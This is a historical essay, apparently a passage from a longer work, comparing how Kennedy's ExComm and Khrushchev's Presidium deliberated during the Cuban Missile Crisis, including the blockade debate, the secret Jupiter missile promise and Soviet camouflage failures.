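Thursday's agreement broke down on Friday. According to Teaching American History's *Record of Meeting During the Cuban Missile Crisis*, when one participant at the State Department meeting described a tentative consensus for a blockade, Taylor quickly answered that he had not concurred and that the Chiefs had reserved their position. Bundy said he had changed his mind during a sleepless night and now wanted an air strike. Former secretary of state Dean Acheson agreed, as did Dillon, McCone and Taylor. Robert Kennedy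 replied with a grin that he too had spoken to the president, and that a surprise attack like Pearl Harbor was not in the American tradition. He wanted action that left the Soviets a chance to pull back.

Rusk then suggested that separate working groups develop the blockade and the air strike. According to Robert Kennedy's memoir, the best-known account of the procedure, each group wrote out its plan, the groups exchanged papers in the early afternoon and criticised them, and each then took back its own paper to answer the criticisms. The memoir is unreliable on much else, but Naftali and Zelikow, working partly from a State Department lawyer's minutes, also describe hours of discussion within and between the groups.

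Writing plans forced the advisers to settle questions they had been able to ignore. Lawyers from the Justice and State Departments told them that the United States could impose a blockade without declaring war and could get authority for it from the Organization of American States. Martin predicted that the organisation would agree. Robert Kennedy pressed him, because asking and failing would be disastrous, but Martin stood by his estimate.

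The blockade's supporters also discovered how much they disagreed. McNamara saw it as a prelude to negotiation. Others wanted to combine it with a stern demand that the Soviets remove the missiles. Llewellyn Thompson had proposed this on Thursday, and McNamara had called it the more dangerous form of the blockade.

Late in the afternoon the two camps began to move closer. Supporters of the blockade would accept military action only if the Soviets first had a chance to back out, and supporters of the air strike would not accept a plan that left the missiles in place. Dillon suggested that a blockade could deliver an ultimatum, with further pressure or an attack to follow. This made sense only if an air strike could still succeed after a blockade had removed the element of surprise. McNamara and some military representatives now said it might, though Taylor had doubts. Robert Kennedy "took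 particular note of this shift," and by the end of the day he was describing the blockade as a first step that ruled nothing out.

The drafting groups' most useful work was connecting the blockade and the air strike. These had been competing options on Tuesday, but by Friday night many of the advisers could treat them as two stages of one plan. The quarantine was useful as a delay only if it came before the strike.

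### The options and their advocates

Several advisers changed their positions during the week, so the table gives dates where the timing matters. It draws on the transcripts and minutes that Naftali and Zelikow edited.

| Option | Main advocates, 16–20 October | Main argument | Main objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | Nobody for long, though McNamara doubted that the missiles changed the strategic balance | The Soviets could already destroy American cities | Kennedy had warned that he would act, and expected more pressure on Berlin if he did not |
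| Diplomacy alone | Stevenson on 16 October; Martin, for a message to Castro | The missiles might go without a war | The Soviets would gain warning and time to finish the sites |
| Offer a missile trade at once | Stevenson | The Soviets would want something in return | It would look like a retreat under pressure |
| Bomb only the missiles | Bundy and President Kennedy on 16 October | It matched the September warning | It would miss some missiles and leave aircraft able to hit back |
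| Bomb the missiles, aircraft and air defences | Taylor and the Joint Chiefs | The United States would never again have the advantage of surprise | It would kill thousands of Russians and probably lead to an invasion |
| Invade | Robert Kennedy on 16 October; Wheeler | Only occupation could make sure of every missile | It would tie down forces that might be needed over Berlin |
| Blockade, then negotiate | McNamara, Stevenson, apparently Sorensen | It was the least likely to start a general war | It would be slow and would leave the missiles in place |
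| Blockade, freeze work on the sites, then decide | Rusk | United Nations observers could watch the sites while Washington consulted its allies | The missiles would stay for the time being |
| Blockade with a demand, then bomb if the Soviets refuse | Thompson, Dillon, McCone, Robert Kennedy | It gave the Soviets a chance to withdraw and avoided a surprise attack | By then the missiles might be hidden or ready to fire |

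The missile trade was always closer to the discussion than early accounts suggested. On the first evening Kennedy compared Khrushchev's move to the United States suddenly putting a large number of missiles in Turkey, which he said would be "goddamn dangerous." Bundy replied, "Well, we did, Mr. President." By Friday McNamara was saying that the United States would have to give up at least its missiles in Turkey. Most of the advisers who objected to a trade that week opposed offering one before Khrushchev had asked for anything.

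### The council meeting of 20 October

Kennedy returned from Chicago on Saturday 20 October, pretending to have a cold, and met the National Security Council for two hours and forty minutes in the White House residence. His microphones did not cover the residence, so historians depend on minutes by Bromley Smith, the council's executive secretary. In *Minutes of History*, Gibson (2022) compared tapes of four council meetings under Kennedy and Nixon with the written records, including two sets of Smith's minutes, and found that note-takers had to leave out so much that they could easily omit signs of disagreement. Smith's minutes of the 20 October meeting still record plenty of disagreement, so the real argument was probably even sharper.

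McNamara presented the blockade and acknowledged that it would take a long time to remove the missiles, cause serious political trouble at home and perhaps make the United States look weaker. Bundy then handed the president the plan for an air strike, which McNamara warned would destroy two-thirds of the missiles at best.

Dillon said the missiles were not negotiable, because any concession the Soviets accepted would be too great. Sorensen later remembered an awkward silence after Dillon and McCone contradicted McNamara in front of the president. Gilpatric, who seldom spoke at such meetings when McNamara was there, broke it by supporting the blockade.

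Stevenson went furthest towards a settlement. He wanted to offer the Soviets the withdrawal of the missiles in Turkey and the evacuation of Guantánamo, the American naval base in Cuba. Kennedy sharply rejected giving up the base because he thought it would make the United States look frightened. He was willing to discuss the Turkish missiles, but only later. Stevenson argued for the trade again before the meeting ended, and Paul Nitze, an assistant secretary of defense, flatly opposed it. Kennedy nevertheless asked Nitze to study how withdrawing the missiles from Turkey and Italy would affect NATO, so his staff began work on an option he had just declined to offer.

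Kennedy chose a blockade combined with a demand that Khrushchev remove the missiles. He wanted the air strike held in reserve and limited to the missiles and their sites. Naftali and Zelikow place him midway between the hawks, who wanted to use force at once, and the doves, who wanted to negotiate. That evening he telephoned McCone to say that he had decided on the course McCone recommended. This was not quite true, since McCone wanted a seventy-two-hour deadline and Kennedy never set one, but the call helped keep McCone on his side. The Chiefs needed more persuading. Kennedy told Taylor that he knew they were unhappy and trusted them to support him. Taylor told the Chiefs "This was not one of our better days" when he returned to the Pentagon.

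### Whether Kennedy had already decided

Cohn argues that Kennedy had made up his mind before the council met and used the later meetings mainly to build support. On 1 October, two weeks before a U-2 photographed the missiles, McNamara and the Chiefs decided to alert the commander of the Atlantic Fleet to be ready for a blockade. Two days later the commander began preparing his forces, using a planned exercise as cover. Sorensen wrote that Kennedy had moved from the air strike to the blockade by 18 October. Kenneth O'Donnell, another aide, recalled that by the morning of Friday, 19 October, Kennedy had definitely decided but still wanted a consensus. At that day's meeting Sorensen complained that the group was not serving the president well. He then left to write a speech announcing a blockade and, as far as Cohn can tell, never wrote one announcing an air strike.

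The naval preparations are weaker evidence that Kennedy preferred a blockade than Cohn suggests. American forces were also preparing for air strikes and an invasion, and by her own account the existing plans treated a blockade only as an addition to one of those. The preparations did make a blockade easier to carry out, but the navy could have made them whether or not Kennedy preferred one. On 16 October he had all but promised his advisers an attack on the missile sites.

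Cohn is also inconsistent about when Kennedy asked his brother and Sorensen to pull the group together. She puts it on the morning of 18 October in one place and on the morning of the 19th, after he had met the Chiefs, in another. Naftali and Zelikow give the later date, which leaves little more than a day between the request and the council meeting. During that day the advisers worked out how a blockade and an air strike could fit together. By the morning of the 19th Kennedy had probably decided to start with a blockade, but he had not decided what to demand, what to offer, or what to do if it failed.

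Cohn is more convincing about what Kennedy wanted from his advisers once he had chosen. He needed the cabinet and the Chiefs to carry out a policy that many of them disliked. "The ones whose plans we're not taking are the lucky ones," he told them. At ten in the morning on Sunday, 21 October, he gave Rusk and McNamara his final approval for the blockade, and at 11:30 he heard the military case for an air strike again. His advisers also brought their individual recommendations in writing that morning, as Robert Kennedy had asked, but the president refused to collect them. Cohn suggests that he may not have wanted a record of who had opposed him. On Monday he told the ExComm to regard the policy as a consensus they had all helped to reach, and to "sing one song." Earlier, when O'Donnell asked what he would do if he couldn't get a consensus, Kennedy said he would decide anyway, because he had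 the responsibility.

### Allison's three models

In *Essence of Decision* (1971), the political scientist Graham Allison used the crisis to set out three ways of explaining what governments do. In the rational actor model, a government acts like one person who picks the option that best serves its aims. On this view, Kennedy chose the quarantine because it was stronger than a protest and less dangerous than bombing. The organisational model explains actions by routines and existing plans. It helps to explain why Kennedy kept asking about a small air strike while the Chiefs kept offering a large one, and why the navy could mount a blockade within days. In the governmental politics model, decisions come out of bargaining among officials with different interests and different access to the leader. Allison pointed to an alliance of McNamara, Robert Kennedy and Sorensen, whom the president admired,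 against air strike advocates he was less close to, such as McCone, Nitze and Acheson.

The rational actor model fits the reasons Kennedy gave, but it takes the list of options as given. The other two models do more to explain where the list came from and why the advisers whose options were rejected went along. The evidence for the bargaining account has a weakness. Gibson notes that Allison wrote before anyone outside the White House knew of the tapes, and relied particularly on the memoirs of Robert Kennedy and Sorensen. Both men belonged to the three-man alliance whose option was chosen.

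### Groupthink and its critics

The psychologist Irving Janis used the term "groupthink" for what happens when members of a close group suppress their doubts to preserve agreement. He thought the planning of the Bay of Pigs was the best example in Kennedy's presidency. The ExComm included many of the same people eighteen months later, but Janis thought they had learned to avoid groupthink, and he credited changes in how they worked. Members were to question every part of the problem and not speak only for their own departments. They met without formal agendas, called in outside experts and split into subgroups. Kennedy stayed away from some sessions so that they would not simply follow his lead. Robert Kennedy and Sorensen had the job of challenging weak arguments.

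The events of 19 October support him, because members who disagreed about bombing said so freely. Bundy changed his position overnight, Taylor refused to be counted as part of a consensus, and the advisers wrote opposing plans.

Sheldon Stern's reading of the tapes casts doubt on the claim that the ExComm's members met as equals. Robert Kennedy wrote in his memoir that the group had no rank and no chairman, and that Rusk often could not attend. In History News Network's *The Cuban Missile Crisis ExComm Meetings*, Stern writes that Rusk attended nineteen of the twenty recorded meetings and was the only participant who openly challenged Robert Kennedy's aggressive proposals. If the others were reluctant to contradict the president's brother, the president's absence did less to help them speak freely than Janis supposed. Cohn quotes a participant who recalled that "we all knew little brother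 was watching" and keeping a list of where everyone stood.

Stern goes further and calls Robert Kennedy hawkish throughout the crisis. This is too simple for 19 and 20 October, when Kennedy argued in untaped meetings for a blockade before any attack. But even then he was not the dove his memoir describes. He valued the blockade largely as a way to reach an air strike without the disgrace of a surprise attack, and on the 20th he still spoke of a last chance to destroy Castro.

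Gibson's *Talk at the Brink* raises a different objection. It applies conversation analysis, the detailed study of how people take turns, interrupt and answer one another, to the ExComm's discussions. Gibson argues that the advisers repeatedly talked through the same possible futures, and sometimes settled on an action only after they had stopped mentioning its most frightening consequences. His main example is the blockade. If it failed, the United States might have to bomb missiles that had become operational in the meantime, a prospect that had alarmed members earlier in the week. On Gibson's account, support for the blockade grew as people stopped spelling this out. A change of subject or a vague phrase could keep the risk out of the discussion without anyone deliberately hiding a doubt.

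The minutes of 20 October weaken this claim. At that meeting, Dillon said a blockade would make the military's task much harder, and Rusk put his question to Taylor about attacking operational missiles. So Kennedy heard the danger stated before he made his choice. Gibson's argument may still explain how the advisers came to favour a blockade during the taped discussions earlier in the week, but it cannot explain the final decision.

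Members of a group can also argue freely and still share a mistaken assumption. In *The Application of the Theory of Groupthink to the Cuban Missile Crisis*, a paper for the American Historical Association's annual meeting, Qureshi (2026) argues that the Kennedy administration wrongly assumed Khrushchev had sent the missiles as part of a wider plan against West Berlin. In her view, he was responding to the American missiles in Turkey and to covert operations against Cuba.

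Kennedy gave Berlin great weight, and told the Chiefs there wasn't any doubt that it mattered most to the Soviets. But his advisers had considered other explanations for the missiles. On the first evening Ball and Alexis Johnson, another senior State Department official, suggested that Khrushchev was making up for his shortage of long-range missiles, which historians now count among his main motives. Nobody in that exchange suggested that he might want to protect Cuba from an invasion. A little later in the same meeting Bundy asked Kennedy to approve a list of sabotage operations in Cuba, and neither man connected the two subjects.

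This seems to be a failure, though not quite the one Janis described, since there is no sign that anyone thought of Cuba's defence as a motive and kept quiet about it. Splitting into rival groups would not have helped, because both groups started from the same belief. They would have needed someone who could explain how Cuba looked from Moscow or Havana.

Qureshi also argues that the White House punished Stevenson for dissenting by smearing him as an appeaser. O'Donnell remembered the president defending Stevenson at the time, saying that the argument needed to be made and nobody else had the courage to make it. But in December 1962 a magazine article for which Kennedy was a source quoted an unnamed official saying that Stevenson had "wanted a Munich." The article came too late to silence anyone in October, but officials would have learned from it to be careful about proposing concessions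 in the next crisis, even though Kennedy had ended up making the one Stevenson recommended.

### The promise about the Jupiters

On Saturday, 27 October, Khrushchev publicly demanded the removal of the Jupiters, which revived the idea of a trade and dominated the ExComm's discussion. *The Eleventh Hour of the Cuban Missile Crisis* (Welch and Blight, 1987) introduced newly transcribed tapes of that day's meetings. They show Kennedy repeatedly saying that many people would think the Soviet offer fair. The Jupiters were obsolete, and he expected NATO to condemn him if he turned down a trade and a war then spread to Europe.

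Most of Kennedy's advisers opposed trading the Jupiter missiles in Turkey for the Soviet missiles in Cuba. American diplomats in Paris and Ankara had warned that a public trade would seriously damage NATO and relations with Turkey, and the Turkish government rejected the idea that same day. Thompson argued that Khrushchev might settle without the Jupiters, and Kennedy reluctantly approved a formal reply that left them out. Welch and Blight think Thompson was the only ExComm member who judged the Soviet position accurately. Stern finds Thompson's advice erratic and notes that he was among the most persistent opponents of the trade Kennedy then made.

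Before his brother went to see Dobrynin, Kennedy took a small group into his office, including Rusk, McNamara, Bundy and Thompson. Bundy later recalled that Rusk proposed that Robert Kennedy tell Dobrynin there could be no public bargain over the Jupiters, but that the president meant to remove them once the crisis was over. Everyone in the room agreed to tell nobody else. Robert Kennedy met Dobrynin at 7:45 that evening. According to Welch and Blight, nobody ever told Taylor or Nitze about this meeting.

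The ExComm met again at nine. McNamara recommended calling up air reserve squadrons, and Kennedy agreed. When McNamara also wanted ships to carry invasion troops, Kennedy asked him to wait because they were trying to get a settlement. Those who knew about the promise would have understood this remark differently from those who did not. Robert Kennedy, who had just delivered the promise, wrote his brother a note, apparently during this meeting, saying that if they attacked they should "go in hard."

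Robert Kennedy wrote in his memoir that he told Dobrynin the president had ordered the Jupiters removed some time before. The president had probably given no such order. Welch and Blight find no sign in the transcript that the ExComm knew of one, and suspect there was little more than a vague intention to remove the missiles later. Stern says flatly that the president never gave the order. The claim made it easier to describe the promise to remove the missiles as something other than a trade.

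Kennedy also prepared a fallback that even fewer people knew about. Rusk revealed in 1987 that the president had told him to dictate a statement to Andrew Cordier, a former United Nations official then at Columbia University. U Thant, the acting head of the United Nations, would use the statement to propose removing both the Jupiters and the missiles in Cuba, so that Kennedy could accept a public trade without appearing to yield to Moscow. Cordier was to pass it on only if he received a further signal, which never came. The story rests on Rusk's memory 25 years later. If he was right, Kennedy was keeping open a public trade that most of the ExComm had spent the day opposing, though nobody can know whether he would have gone through with it.

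Group deliberation only partly explains the outcome. The ExComm had supplied the idea of a trade, which McNamara and Stevenson raised a week before Khrushchev demanded one. Its members had also explained why a public trade would hurt the alliance, and keeping the promise secret met that objection. But if Kennedy had followed the majority that Saturday, he would have sent only the formal reply. Stern says that Kennedy rejected almost unanimous advice. That describes the meetings fairly, although some of the same advisers accepted the private promise within hours, which suggests that they objected more to a visible bargain than to losing the missiles.

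Deliberation deserves more credit for the quarantine. Over a week of argument, the plan grew from a few sentences about future shipments into a first step that came with a demand and kept an air strike in reserve. Even then, Kennedy had to choose among versions that his advisers still disputed, and a president more impressed by LeMay could have chosen the air strike after hearing the same arguments.

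Keeping the promise secret also made the ExComm less useful. Taylor and Nitze went on advising about an attack without knowing what the president had offered to avoid it. If Khrushchev had answered ambiguously about the Jupiters on Sunday, Kennedy could have discussed it openly with only the few people who had been in his office the night before.

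## How Khrushchev and the Soviet Presidium decided

Kennedy had to work around advisers who opposed a trade, but Khrushchev met no such resistance from his colleagues on the Presidium. In May 1962 they approved his proposal to send the missiles, and in October they approved his proposal to remove them.

For about thirty years outsiders knew almost nothing of these meetings. Then the Russian historian Aleksandr Fursenko and his co-author Timothy Naftali gained access to a usually closed Kremlin archive and wrote a history of the crisis centred on Moscow. Thomas Blanton describes their work in an introduction for the Cold War International History Project, which publishes documents from communist archives. The book's main source was Malin's notes of Presidium meetings, which readers can now check because Naftali and the historian Mark Kramer have since translated them. The book's KGB and military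 intelligence sources are harder to check, because only selected scholars can use the Russian archives.

### The decision to send the missiles

Khrushchev returned from a week in Bulgaria on 20 May and met with the Presidium the next day. To help Cuba "remain firm," he proposed a joint defence treaty with Castro and nuclear missiles under Soviet command. "Carry this out secretly. Then declare it," he said, adding that this would be "an offensive policy." Malin's record of the discussion, in the Wilson Center Digital Archive's *Presidium Protocol 32* (1962), is only a few lines long and contains no replies. The Presidium adopted the plan on 24 May.

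The notes fit both motives that historians now rank highest. Khrushchev presented the missiles as help for Cuba, but the phrase "offensive policy" suggests an aim beyond protecting it, unless he meant a diplomatic offensive. In memoirs he later taped, published in Time's *Khrushchev's Secret Tapes*, he said he had been haunted by the knowledge that the Americans could not stomach having Castro's Cuba next door. Khrushchev also needed a success because, as Morgan points out, his farm reforms had collapsed and he had failed to intimidate Kennedy over Berlin. The American Jupiter missiles in Turkey offended him more than they threatened him, and he talked of throwing a hedgehog down Uncle Sam's pants. He may not have separated these motives from one another.

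The evidence that Mikoyan objected comes from Khrushchev himself. According to a summary of his memoirs on RussianSpaceWeb, a website on Soviet rocketry, only Mikoyan dared to call the plan dangerous, and Khrushchev answered that the benefits were worth the risk. Khrushchev admitted that a miscalculation could lead to nuclear war. He had little reason to invent a warning he had ignored, so the story is probably true, but the notes from May do not confirm it, although Mikoyan attended the meeting that adopted the plan.

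In September 1959, some of Khrushchev's colleagues thought it hopeless to tie the Soviet Union to Castro's revolution, but he overruled them and let Czechoslovakia and Poland sell Castro weapons, as the Cold War International History Project recounts. In 1962 he took more care to involve the others. He wrote "agree" at the top of the military's proposal, and fifteen other senior leaders signed below. Radchenko and Zubok (2023) conclude in *Blundering on the brink* that he wanted nobody in the leadership to be able to disown the operation if it failed.

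### What nobody examined

Khrushchev's plan depended on hiding the missiles until they were ready. Marshal Sergei Biryuzov, commander of the Strategic Missile Forces, was responsible for judging whether this could be done. He was an artilleryman who knew little about missiles. At the end of May he flew to Cuba disguised as an agricultural engineer, and he reported that palm trees would hide the missiles.

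In July General Igor Statsenko, the missile division's commander, inspected the proposed sites from a helicopter. The palms stood 40 to 50 feet apart and covered one-sixteenth of the ground. He and his officers reported this at once, but the news apparently never reached Khrushchev. Radchenko and Zubok found the episode in military files that the Russian defence ministry opened in May 2022. The Wilson Center has put more than thirty of these files online in English. According to the Center, Soviet troops also complained of blown fuses, corrosion and generator failures in the tropical climate, and Moscow did nothing until August.

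In June Aleksei Dementyev, a Soviet military adviser in Cuba, started to warn Khrushchev in person that nobody could hide the missiles from American U-2s, but Rodion Malinovsky, the defence minister, kicked Dementyev under the table. Later General Issa Pliyev, the commander of Soviet forces in Cuba, twice asked Moscow for permission to move some of the sites. The general staff refused both times, partly because some of the new locations did not match its directive.

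The files show that officers on the island knew they had to hide the missiles and proposed better places for them, but their superiors would not reopen a decision that Khrushchev had already approved. Radchenko and Zubok use this evidence against a well-known explanation in the revised edition of *Essence of Decision*, where Allison and Philip Zelikow blamed the poor camouflage on routine, since Soviet missile crews had never needed to hide their sites before. Radchenko and Zubok's account is more convincing, but many of the files are reports that officers wrote after the operation had failed, when each had a reason to blame someone else. Even Biryuzov complained afterwards that the general staff had centralised everything.

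The Soviet leaders also seem to have had no plan in case the Americans found the missiles early. They knew American aircraft were watching the ships. On 1 July, according to the Wilson Center Digital Archive's *Presidium Protocol No. 39* (1962), they agreed only to complain that the flights impeded shipping. The same day they adopted a draft treaty with Cuba that would have given the missiles a legal basis. Khrushchev never published it, because he feared the United States would intervene before the missiles were in place. Malin's notes contain no discussion of sending the missiles openly, as the Americans had done in Turkey, though Khrushchev thought the two cases were equivalent.

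Mikoyan is missing from the attendance list for the Presidium meeting of 10 June, when Biryuzov's delegation reported on its trip. The Wilson Center Digital Archive's *Presidium Protocol 35* (1962) records the prediction that "we will win this operation." The Presidium asked two officials to examine the plan "from a practical standpoint" only at the end of that meeting, more than two weeks after adopting it.

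### The night of 22 October

On 22 October Soviet diplomats and intelligence officers learned that Kennedy was about to make a major announcement about Cuba. The Presidium met at ten that evening, Moscow time, without knowing what he would say. According to the Wilson Center Digital Archive's *Presidium Protocol 60* (1962), Malinovsky thought it was an election stunt, and that even if Kennedy did declare an invasion, it would not begin for another day. Khrushchev agreed but was plainly worried. He said the Soviet Union had wanted to intimidate and restrain the United States, not to start a war, and that an American attack and a Soviet response could grow into a large war.

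Khrushchev then listed what Moscow might do. It could announce on the radio that it already had an agreement with Cuba. It could say that all the weapons belonged to the Cubans, who would respond to an attack themselves. Or it could hold back the strategic missiles and use the tactical ones. He regretted not having published the treaty. The Presidium could have weighed all of this in May, when it had months to think.

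The instructions to Pliyev changed as the leaders talked. At first his troops were to go to combat readiness and use no nuclear weapons. One line later in Malin's notes, Pliyev could use tactical nuclear weapons if American airborne troops landed, but was not to fire the strategic missiles without orders. Malin had left the word "not" out of that restriction, and the translator had to supply it. Malinovsky then asked the others to wait until one in the morning, saying that otherwise "they" (presumably the Americans) would have grounds for using nuclear weapons.

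The text of Kennedy's speech arrived at about one o'clock. He was announcing a blockade rather than an invasion. According to Radchenko and Zubok, the order that General Pliyev finally received in Cuba barred him from using any nuclear weapons without orders from Moscow. Moscow had gained only about three hours, but if the Presidium had sent the earlier version at once, Pliyev would have had permission to fire tactical nuclear weapons at an American landing. Historians still dispute whether he already had that permission, and Radchenko and Zubok doubt it. The debate on 22 October suggests that he had no standing written permission, though Khrushchev might have said something to him in person.

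In *Night session of the presidium of the Central Committee, 22-23 October 1962*, Fursenko gives Mikoyan most of the credit for that night. He thinks Mikoyan calmed Khrushchev and discredited Malinovsky, and he finds it hard to imagine a good outcome without Mikoyan. Malin's notes neither confirm nor refute this, since they list Mikoyan as a speaker but don't record what he said. The only request for delay in the notes came from Malinovsky. Mikoyan may well have calmed the meeting, but Khrushchev was already talking about how to avoid a large war.

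The Presidium resumed at 10 a.m., 3 a.m. in Washington, and everyone agreed to recall the ships still far from Cuba. The *Aleksandrovsk*, which carried 24 one-megaton warheads for the intermediate-range missiles and 44 smaller ones for cruise missiles, was to make for the nearest port. The four submarines were to keep going. The Soviet government publicly accused the United States of preparing a third world war, while someone, probably Khrushchev, privately judged the operation "halfway successful, and half not."

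### The turn towards withdrawal

Two days later Khrushchev called the Presidium together and said they might have to dismantle the missiles. Aleksei Serov, an official who sometimes took notes alongside Malin, recorded the argument more fully in the Wilson Center Digital Archive's *Presidium Protocol No. 61* (1962). "This is not capitulation on our part," Khrushchev told the others. He said that if the Soviets fired, the Americans would fire too. He proposed trading the missiles for a firm pledge not to attack Cuba, and said the Soviet Union could still hit the United States from its own territory. His fallback was to withdraw the medium-range missiles and leave the rest.

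Khrushchev presented all this as a success. He said the whole world was now paying attention to Cuba, and the missiles had served their purpose and could return later if necessary. He joked that Kennedy was frightened, like a man who brings a wooden knife on his first bear hunt to clean his trousers. All the members endorsed him. He had not asked Castro, but Malin's shorter version, in the Wilson Center Digital Archive's *Presidium Protocol 61* (1962), adds that Khrushchev was ready to let United Nations inspectors verify the dismantling.

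Khrushchev's reason for changing course that day is less clear. *As Seen by the US*, from JFK: The Last Speech, describes him as believing war was imminent because Kennedy had insisted on the blockade and American forces had gone to DEFCON 2. But Khrushchev told the Presidium that the United States would not attack Cuba. He may have been hiding his fear from colleagues who had signed the plan, or he may have thought war was unlikely but too dangerous to risk for missiles he no longer considered essential.

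His next move supports the second reading. On 27 October the Presidium discussed whether the Americans might attack at once. The speaker, evidently Khrushchev, thought the Americans would not dare and had reconsidered their plans for Cuba, though he could not guarantee it. So he added a condition, that the Americans give up their bases in Turkey and Pakistan. If they did, he said, "we will end up victorious," according to the Wilson Center Digital Archive's *Presidium Protocol 62* (1962). Again everyone supported him. He dictated the letter himself, leaving out Pakistan, and Moscow radio broadcast it at five that afternoon. Someone at the meeting also asked, "Did we commit a mistake or not?" The answer was that they could assess this later.

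### Castro's letter and the acceptance

Castro expected an invasion. In a letter dated 26 October and sent early the next morning, Havana time, he urged Khrushchev to launch a nuclear strike on the United States if the Americans invaded Cuba, which would have meant answering a conventional invasion with nuclear war. Castro later denied proposing this. Khrushchev was appalled. In a note he dictated on 30 October, which Radchenko and Zubok found among the newly opened files, he wondered whether Castro had gone temporarily mad or simply had no brains.

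Radchenko and Zubok call Castro's letter the most disturbing of the events that made Khrushchev eager for a deal. The dictation is weaker evidence for this than it seems, because Khrushchev gave it two days after accepting the deal. Castro had also sent a calmer message through the Soviet ambassador, proposing that Moscow announce its sole control over all Soviet weapons on the island. The Presidium approved that idea on the 27th. Khrushchev had other reasons to hurry, including the loss of Major Anderson's U-2 and another U-2 straying over Soviet territory.

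Khrushchev opened the Presidium's meeting on 28 October by saying that Soviet forces had orders to retaliate if the Americans attacked, and that "we agree to dismantle the missile installations." He then dictated letters to Kennedy and Castro. Dobrynin's report of his talk with Robert Kennedy appears only in a later session that day, according to the Wilson Center Digital Archive's *Presidium Protocol 63* (1962). If Malin's notes follow the order of events, Khrushchev agreed to withdraw the missiles before his colleagues discussed the American offer to remove the Jupiters from Turkey. He could have read Dobrynin's cable beforehand, but nothing in the notes suggests that he made the offer a condition of withdrawal.

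The promise still mattered to Khrushchev. Cables from Moscow to Dobrynin suggest that he wanted Robert Kennedy to use the word "agreement" so that he could describe the withdrawal to his inner circle as an exchange. Moscow radio broadcast his acceptance immediately, and the American Joint Chiefs learned of it from the broadcast, as the Office of the Historian's *October 28, 1962* indicates.

Statsenko's division kept preparing while Khrushchev negotiated. Its first site, with eight launchers, became operational on 20 October, two days later than the Americans thought. By nightfall on the 27th all 24 launchers were ready, close to what American analysts reported and more than a Soviet general later remembered. But the warheads were in storage 70 to 300 miles from the launchers, and trucking them there would have taken 14 to 24 hours. On the 27th Statsenko ordered some of them moved towards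 the farthest regiment, which shortened the wait to about ten hours. The Americans assumed that the missiles had their warheads, so they overestimated how quickly the Soviets could fire.

### The two systems compared

| | Washington | Moscow |
|---|---|---|
| Who could object | The Chiefs, Stevenson and others objected to Kennedy's face, some of them repeatedly | Mikoyan did in May, by Khrushchev's account; officers' warnings stopped below him |
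| Options before the first big decision | About nine in the first week | One in May, as far as the notes show |
| First proposal to decision | Five days, from the evening of 16 October to the morning of the 21st | Three days, from 21 to 24 May |
| How fast the leader changed course | From favouring bombing to favouring a blockade in about three days; a private trade within hours of Khrushchev's demand | From Kennedy's speech to an offer of withdrawal in two days; a higher price two days later; acceptance the day after that |

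The two governments differed most in who could object, and how often. Stevenson lost the argument on 20 October and tried again the next day, proposing a summit meeting and a neutral Cuba. Kennedy turned him down, according to the Office of the Historian's *Summary of Print Volume XI*, but nobody silenced him. The Presidium considered several courses in October, though nearly every idea that Malin or Serov attributed to anyone was Khrushchev's. Soviet note-takers had even more reason than American ones to leave out disagreement, so there may have been more argument than the notes show. But the notes would have to be very misleading to hide anything like the rival drafting groups that Kennedy's advisers formed on 19 October.

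A common conclusion is that one-man rule made both Khrushchev's blunder and his retreat easier. The claim about the blunder is well supported. He asked for an operation that depended on secrecy, chose an unqualified man to judge whether secrecy was possible, and led a system in which officers who knew better could not reach him. Radchenko and Zubok call the result a "remarkably poorly thought-through gamble." They were also writing about Vladimir Putin's invasion of Ukraine, and the comparison encourages them to attribute a great deal to autocracy. Kennedy's government made a comparable mistake without one-man rule at the Bay of Pigs, when he disliked the CIA's plan, watered it down and let it go ahead. In Moscow, though, one-man rule removed several chances to catch the mistake between May and October.

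The case that Khrushchev could retreat more easily than Kennedy is weaker. He didn't change course noticeably faster, even though he faced no congressional elections or critical press and the fifteen leaders who had signed the proposal could not easily blame him for it. He also cared enough about his colleagues' opinion to want a concession he could show them, and two years later they overthrew him. If Fursenko is right, some of the restraint came from Mikoyan, the one colleague who was willing to argue with him.

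One-man rule made it easier for Khrushchev to change course in any direction. On 25 October the Presidium backed an offer that asked only for a pledge about Cuba, and on the 27th it backed a larger demand with no more resistance than before, while the Pentagon was preparing to attack. The retreat depended on Khrushchev's fear of war. Statsenko reported afterwards that his men had been ready to carry out any order from the party and government, so a more reckless leader would probably have met as little opposition from the troops in Cuba as from the Presidium.

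### Mikoyan in Havana

Khrushchev could accept quickly partly because he consulted no allies. Kramer (1995) found in *The "Lessons" of the Cuban Missile Crisis for Warsaw Pact Nuclear Operations* that he told the members of the Warsaw Pact, the Soviet alliance in Eastern Europe, about neither the deployment nor the withdrawal beforehand. Leaving out Castro caused more trouble, because the Presidium had agreed to international inspection on Cuban soil and Castro refused on 28 October to allow it. Khrushchev sent Mikoyan, who had originally doubted the missile plan, to deal with him.

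Mikoyan's main talks with Castro and the other Cuban leaders ran from 3 to 12 November. In *Dismayed by the Actions of the Soviet Union*, Zubok considers them a turning point in Soviet-Cuban relations. In a secret speech to his comrades in 1968, Castro was still describing how the Soviets had sold him out.

Mikoyan also had to face the Soviet officers, many of whom felt humiliated. He joked that the missiles had stood out as if on parade in Red Square, only upright. He told the officers that the missiles had stopped being a deterrent once the Americans found them. Radchenko and Zubok call this preposterous, since a weapon cannot deter a government that does not know it exists. Khrushchev had understood this in May, when he planned to announce the missiles once they were in place.

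The tactical weapons, including the 44 cruise missile warheads from the *Aleksandrovsk*, were still on the island. Khrushchev had first planned to leave them there, but he now had Castro's letter as evidence of what Castro might do with them. Mikoyan spent nearly three weeks dealing with Castro in person before telling him on 22 November that these weapons would leave too. By contrast, Khrushchev had approved the original deployment based on a report from a man who spent a few days on the island and told him what he hoped to hear.

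## What each side misread and how messages travelled

Khrushchev approved the deployment after hearing that palm trees would hide the missiles, and American officers planned an invasion without knowing that the defenders had nuclear weapons for use on the beaches. Both cases involved misperception, a false belief about the opponent's forces, aims or control over its own side. In deception, the opponent causes the false belief on purpose. Acknowledged uncertainty differs from both because people who know they lack a fact can allow for it.

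On 18 October, Gromyko deceived Kennedy by telling him that Soviet aid to Cuba was purely defensive. Other Soviet officials had said similar things all summer, and McNamara (2002), in *Forty Years After 13 Days*, blames these assurances for Washington's failure to prepare a response in advance. US analysts acknowledged that they were unsure whether the ballistic missiles had warheads. They had found none but assumed the missiles had them. McNamara later remembered the CIA believing that no warheads had arrived, but the written evaluations were more careful.

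Nobody made the same allowance for the short-range weapons. American planes had photographed these weapons too, many of which could carry either conventional or nuclear warheads. Morgan calls their nuclear warheads a "known unknown" that a competent planner could have seen and hedged against. The planners misread the situation by proceeding as if the warheads were not there.

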